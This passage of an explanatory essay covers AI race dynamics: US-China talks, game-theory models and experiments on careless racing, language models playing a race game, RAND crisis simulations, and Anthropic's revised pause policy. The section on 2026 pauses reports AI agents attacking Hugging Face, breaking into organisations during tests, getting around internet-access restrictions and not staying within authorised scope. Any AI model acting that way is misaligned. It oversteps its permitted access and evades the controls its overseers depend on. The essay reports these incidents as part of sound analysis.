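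A promise about military decisions also doesn't slow the development of AI. Bessent said it wouldn't affect the competition between the two countries, and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. In Gan's model, such restrictions support an agreement, because a follower whose research capacity grows half as fast needs 13.3 months to catch up instead of 12. But the restrictions may also make China less willing to negotiate.

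Experts don't expect much more soon. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear, VOA reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", but thinks Trump has more freedom to talk because he is confident in the American lead.

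The exchange of testing methods may be the most useful part of the dialogue for a future slowdown. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. If Chinese and American officials ran the same tests and got the same worrying results, they might come closer to agreeing on the hazard. Without that agreement, each could think the other was exaggerating the danger or ignoring it. They could start sharing tests without inspecting each other's data centres. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, with AI regulation reportedly on the agenda, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an investors' website's summary of a report in the *South China Morning Post*.

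## How the choice goes wrong in practice

In most formal models of an AI race, the players work out their best strategy and follow it. Evidence of how people behave comes from experiments and simulated crises, where little is at stake, and from what some AI companies did in 2026, when the stakes were much higher.

### A race in which carelessness spreads

The experiments build on a model from Han, Pereira and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019). Developers race through a fixed number of steps towards a decisive AI. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and go *s* times as fast. Everyone earns a little along the way, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that always skips precautions has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its winnings, and one that skips them half the time has half that risk.

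Suppose the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Two careful developers finish together and share the prize. Two careless ones also share it, but they reach it *s* times as fast and lose it with probability *p*. Two careful developers therefore earn more per round than two careless ones if 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, *p* must exceed 33%.

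Careful play spreads only if the risk is higher than that. Han and colleagues simulate a population of players who tend to copy whoever earns more. If half the prize counts as 1, a careful player gets 1 against another careful player and nothing against a careless one. A careless player gets 2*s*(1 − *p*) against a careful player and *s*(1 − *p*) against another careless one. When a player is equally likely to meet either kind, being careful earns more on average if 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*). At the same speed, that requires a risk above 78%.

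When the risk is between 33% and 78%, all the developers would be better off being careful, but they learn to be careless. Han and colleagues want regulators to enforce safety in this range. The range grows with the number of developers, because a single careless one can take the prize from all the others. If the decisive AI is a long way off, developers can instead tend to be careful, even at some low risks where they would all earn more by going faster. Strict rules would make them worse off in those cases.

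"Better off" refers only to the developers. The model can spread a setback among them, but it does not include harm to the public, so a government should not treat 33% as an acceptable risk.

In that model, every developer competes with every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) gave some players many more rivals than others, and carelessness fell under almost all conditions. Carelessness hardly changed on a grid where everyone had the same number of rivals. They suggest regulators could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected companies. This may work for the wider AI industry, but the few companies at the frontier all compete with each other, which is closer to the original model.

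### What people did

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the model into a game. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

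Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Each round paid much less. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose the safe move and 2 each if both chose the unsafe move. If they chose differently, the player who chose the unsafe move got 2.4 units and the other got 0.6.

Only a winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who made six unsafe moves in nine rounds had a 40% chance of a setback.

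| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Unsafe moves after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 97 | 64% |
| **60%** | 105 | 56% |
| **90%** | 136 | 56% |

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their taste for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, would affect how often they moved unsafely. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group was more careless than the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate difference, but the researchers added that group after seeing the first results.

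The rival's last move was a better predictor of unsafe moves. For a player who had just moved safely and was in an average position, the odds of moving unsafely next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just moved safely, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When the player had just moved unsafely, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. When the researchers estimated a single effect of position across all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to move unsafely. That could be because unsafe moves had put them ahead, which would hide a real fear of falling behind.

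The rules could also explain much of the carelessness, even if players felt no fear. Against a rival who always moves safely, one unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected payoff is 0.9 × 110.4, or about 99 units, compared with 59 for a player who stays safe and ties. Real companies have such a strong reason to cut corners only if a tiny lead wins almost everything.

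Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the carelessness was due to competition. Players couldn't negotiate, and one player's setback hurt nobody else. The findings about the rival's moves and about position came from unplanned analyses, though the finding that players copied their rivals is the better supported of the two. If companies behave similarly, one that takes precautions should let its rivals see them.

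### What language models did

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race and compared seven of them with the human players over the first five rounds.

| Players | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Three Gemini models** | 73% to 83% |

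The human players and the two Claude models played differently in ways the averages don't show. The researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players, but nearly all of the Claude models' games fit just two of them. Claude Opus 5 made unsafe moves almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people changed their behaviour much less.

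The models were also sensitive to wording. Describing a company's executive as very fond of risk instead of very cautious raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' own taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

A language model can choose a plausible move without understanding the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is small and old by 2026 standards, so stronger models may do much better.

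Officials who consult models about AI strategy could run into the same problems, though the study didn't ask models to advise anyone. Two ministries might get opposite recommendations because they used different models, or because one asked the model to answer as a cautious diplomat and the other as a military planner. Asking one model a hundred times would not give a hundred independent opinions. An official could put the question to several models, change the order and names of the options, and check the arithmetic separately. If the recommendation changes when only the wording does, it isn't evidence for either strategy.

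### Officials and experts in simulated crises

RAND runs exercises in which participants advise the US president during an imagined AI crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for support.

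Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies, but otherwise disagreed along familiar lines. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought being first would bring a decisive advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

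Players also wanted the government to be able to check claims about AI, including China's 12-month timetable and the American company's announcement. This may be the exercise's most useful result, because better information would help whichever strategy a president chose.

Girven, who works on the RAND series, counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios in a year, and RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its page *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus caused a pandemic. They involved 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four more exercises, in which players acted as the president's top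 national security advisers.

In an older game, Intelligence Rising, players explore how AI might develop over a longer period. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races made the simulated world less stable, and players struggled to reconcile companies' interests with those of governments. Companies in the games tended to neglect safety, and some players deceived the others after signing agreements. The paper concludes that international cooperation is crucial to reducing catastrophic risks.

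These exercises can reveal gaps in a plan, but they are poor evidence of what governments would do. The Two Moonshots players were told at the start that China was racing, so they were unlikely to conclude that there was no race. They also faced no real consequences for choosing badly, such as losing an election or a war. Six runs are also very few. Even if all six groups had chosen to speed up, which is not what RAND reports, the true share of such groups that would speed up could be as low as about 60%, because at that rate all six would still do so about one time in twenty.

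### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the dangers of its models, used to include a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

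The change has a reasonable defence. If rivals will carry on anyway, a company that stops alone may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. A promise the company would break under pressure is also worth less than a weaker one it would keep.

But the new condition removes most of the promise. By one measure, Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level in the summer of 2026, so neither had a significant lead. If both companies followed this rule, neither would have to pause, even if each would gladly stop if the other did. A promise to pause if named competitors did the same would address the fear of stopping alone and still leave a joint pause possible.

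### The pauses of 2026

Both companies held back some of their work within months of Transformer's report on the new policy, so the report's headline, *The end of voluntary pauses*, was premature.

| Action | What came before it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI pauses some internal work on its Astra model, August** | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest danger level for hacking | Until the work met stricter controls |
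| **OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models, August** | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Two weeks |
| **Anthropic halts outside hacking tests and pauses riskier training, August** | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests | Several weeks for the training |
| **OpenAI pauses most work with its most capable models, September** | An agent got around restrictions on internet access | No fixed end |
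| **OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September** | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | No new date in the first reports |

The August training pause covered only the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for deployment. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

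The September pause was broader and covered other training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models, as well as their use with outside tools. News agencies disagreed about the cause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traced it to an incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. Outsiders can't judge whether a company has fixed a problem if they don't know which problem made it stop. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it had not announced a restart by early October.

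*The Wall Street Journal* revealed OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision delayed a release, so it did not by itself stop the company from building stronger models.

Outsiders checked the Hugging Face attack more thoroughly than they checked any pause. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published reports in August on what the agents did. Accounts of what the companies stopped, and for how long, come mainly from the companies themselves. The embedded evaluators that both companies promised in September could check future pauses, if they are free to publish their findings.

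These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes slow down alone, but weaker evidence that they would stop for long. Most came after something had gone wrong, and those with a known length lasted only weeks. The first pause in the table is more encouraging, because OpenAI had defined the danger level in advance and acted before it was sure that the model had reached it.

### Five failures and their signs

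The experiments, exercises and company decisions suggest five ways in which a choice about pace can go wrong.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| **Caution abandoned when behind** | Safety tests become shorter after a rival's release |
| **Conditions rewritten as they bind** | A commitment becomes weaker when it is about to cost something, without new evidence that the danger is lower |
| **A rival's speed assumed and not checked** | A plan gives no source or date for its estimate of the rival's progress |
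| **Time gained but not spent on safety** | Nobody can name safety work that the delay made possible |
| **Slowing that mainly protects incumbents** | A rule costs newcomers more than it costs the companies that proposed it |

A company that is behind can reasonably argue that its less capable models need less testing, provided it tests them as thoroughly as the leader tested similar models. The argument is bad if the company skips tests to catch up, because it will then reach the leader's level with less practice at making models safe. Shorter tests can be just as good if better tools do the same checks in less time. Leaders need watching too, because the human players' tendency to copy a rival's unsafe moves didn't depend on being behind.

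Changing a commitment can also be sensible, since adaptive plans are supposed to change with new evidence. A speed limit is easier to keep if it already adjusts to each new result as its author would choose. Anthropic's old promise may have failed because it required a sacrifice the company was no longer willing to make. The new policy is still a partial case of the second failure, because Anthropic weakened the promise to avoid falling behind, not because it had found that its models were safer. A company could guard against this by stating in advance what evidence would justify a weaker rule and having someone outside the company confirm that evidence.

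Governments rarely have complete information about a rival, and waiting for it could mean being overtaken. If falling behind would be permanent, overestimating the rival may be safer than underestimating it. But in the earlier time budget for a unilateral slowdown, a seven-month lead allowed a two-month stop and a four-month lead allowed none, so overestimating the rival by three months would rule out a stop that was possible. Acting on an exaggerated estimate could also persuade the rival to race. An official who has to assume the worst for now should at least order the intelligence work that could correct the assumption, and set a date to review it.

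Some pauses don't need to produce any safety research. If a company stops because its agents have escaped their restrictions, it can restart once it has repaired and tested the restrictions. It shouldn't then claim that the pause made its future models much safer. At the rate Gan assumes, which nobody has measured, two weeks of safety research would reduce later danger by about 4%. A company that pauses to catch up on safety should report how many staff and how much computing power it moved to that work, and whether its safety teams afterwards found more of the flaws that testers had planted.

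Established companies may support rules that keep competitors out. Suppose every developer has to spend $20 million a year on safety tests. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million. Amodei's June proposal largely avoids this problem because it exempts developers with low revenue and research spending. A cap on capability could still protect the leaders by stopping others from overtaking them.

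A rule that benefits its supporters may still be a good one, and in several models a race with fewer companies is less dangerous. What companies would give up is therefore more informative than their motives. A leading company that offers to stop its own training first, and lets outsiders verify that it has, has a better claim to be acting for safety than one that proposes limits on everyone else first.
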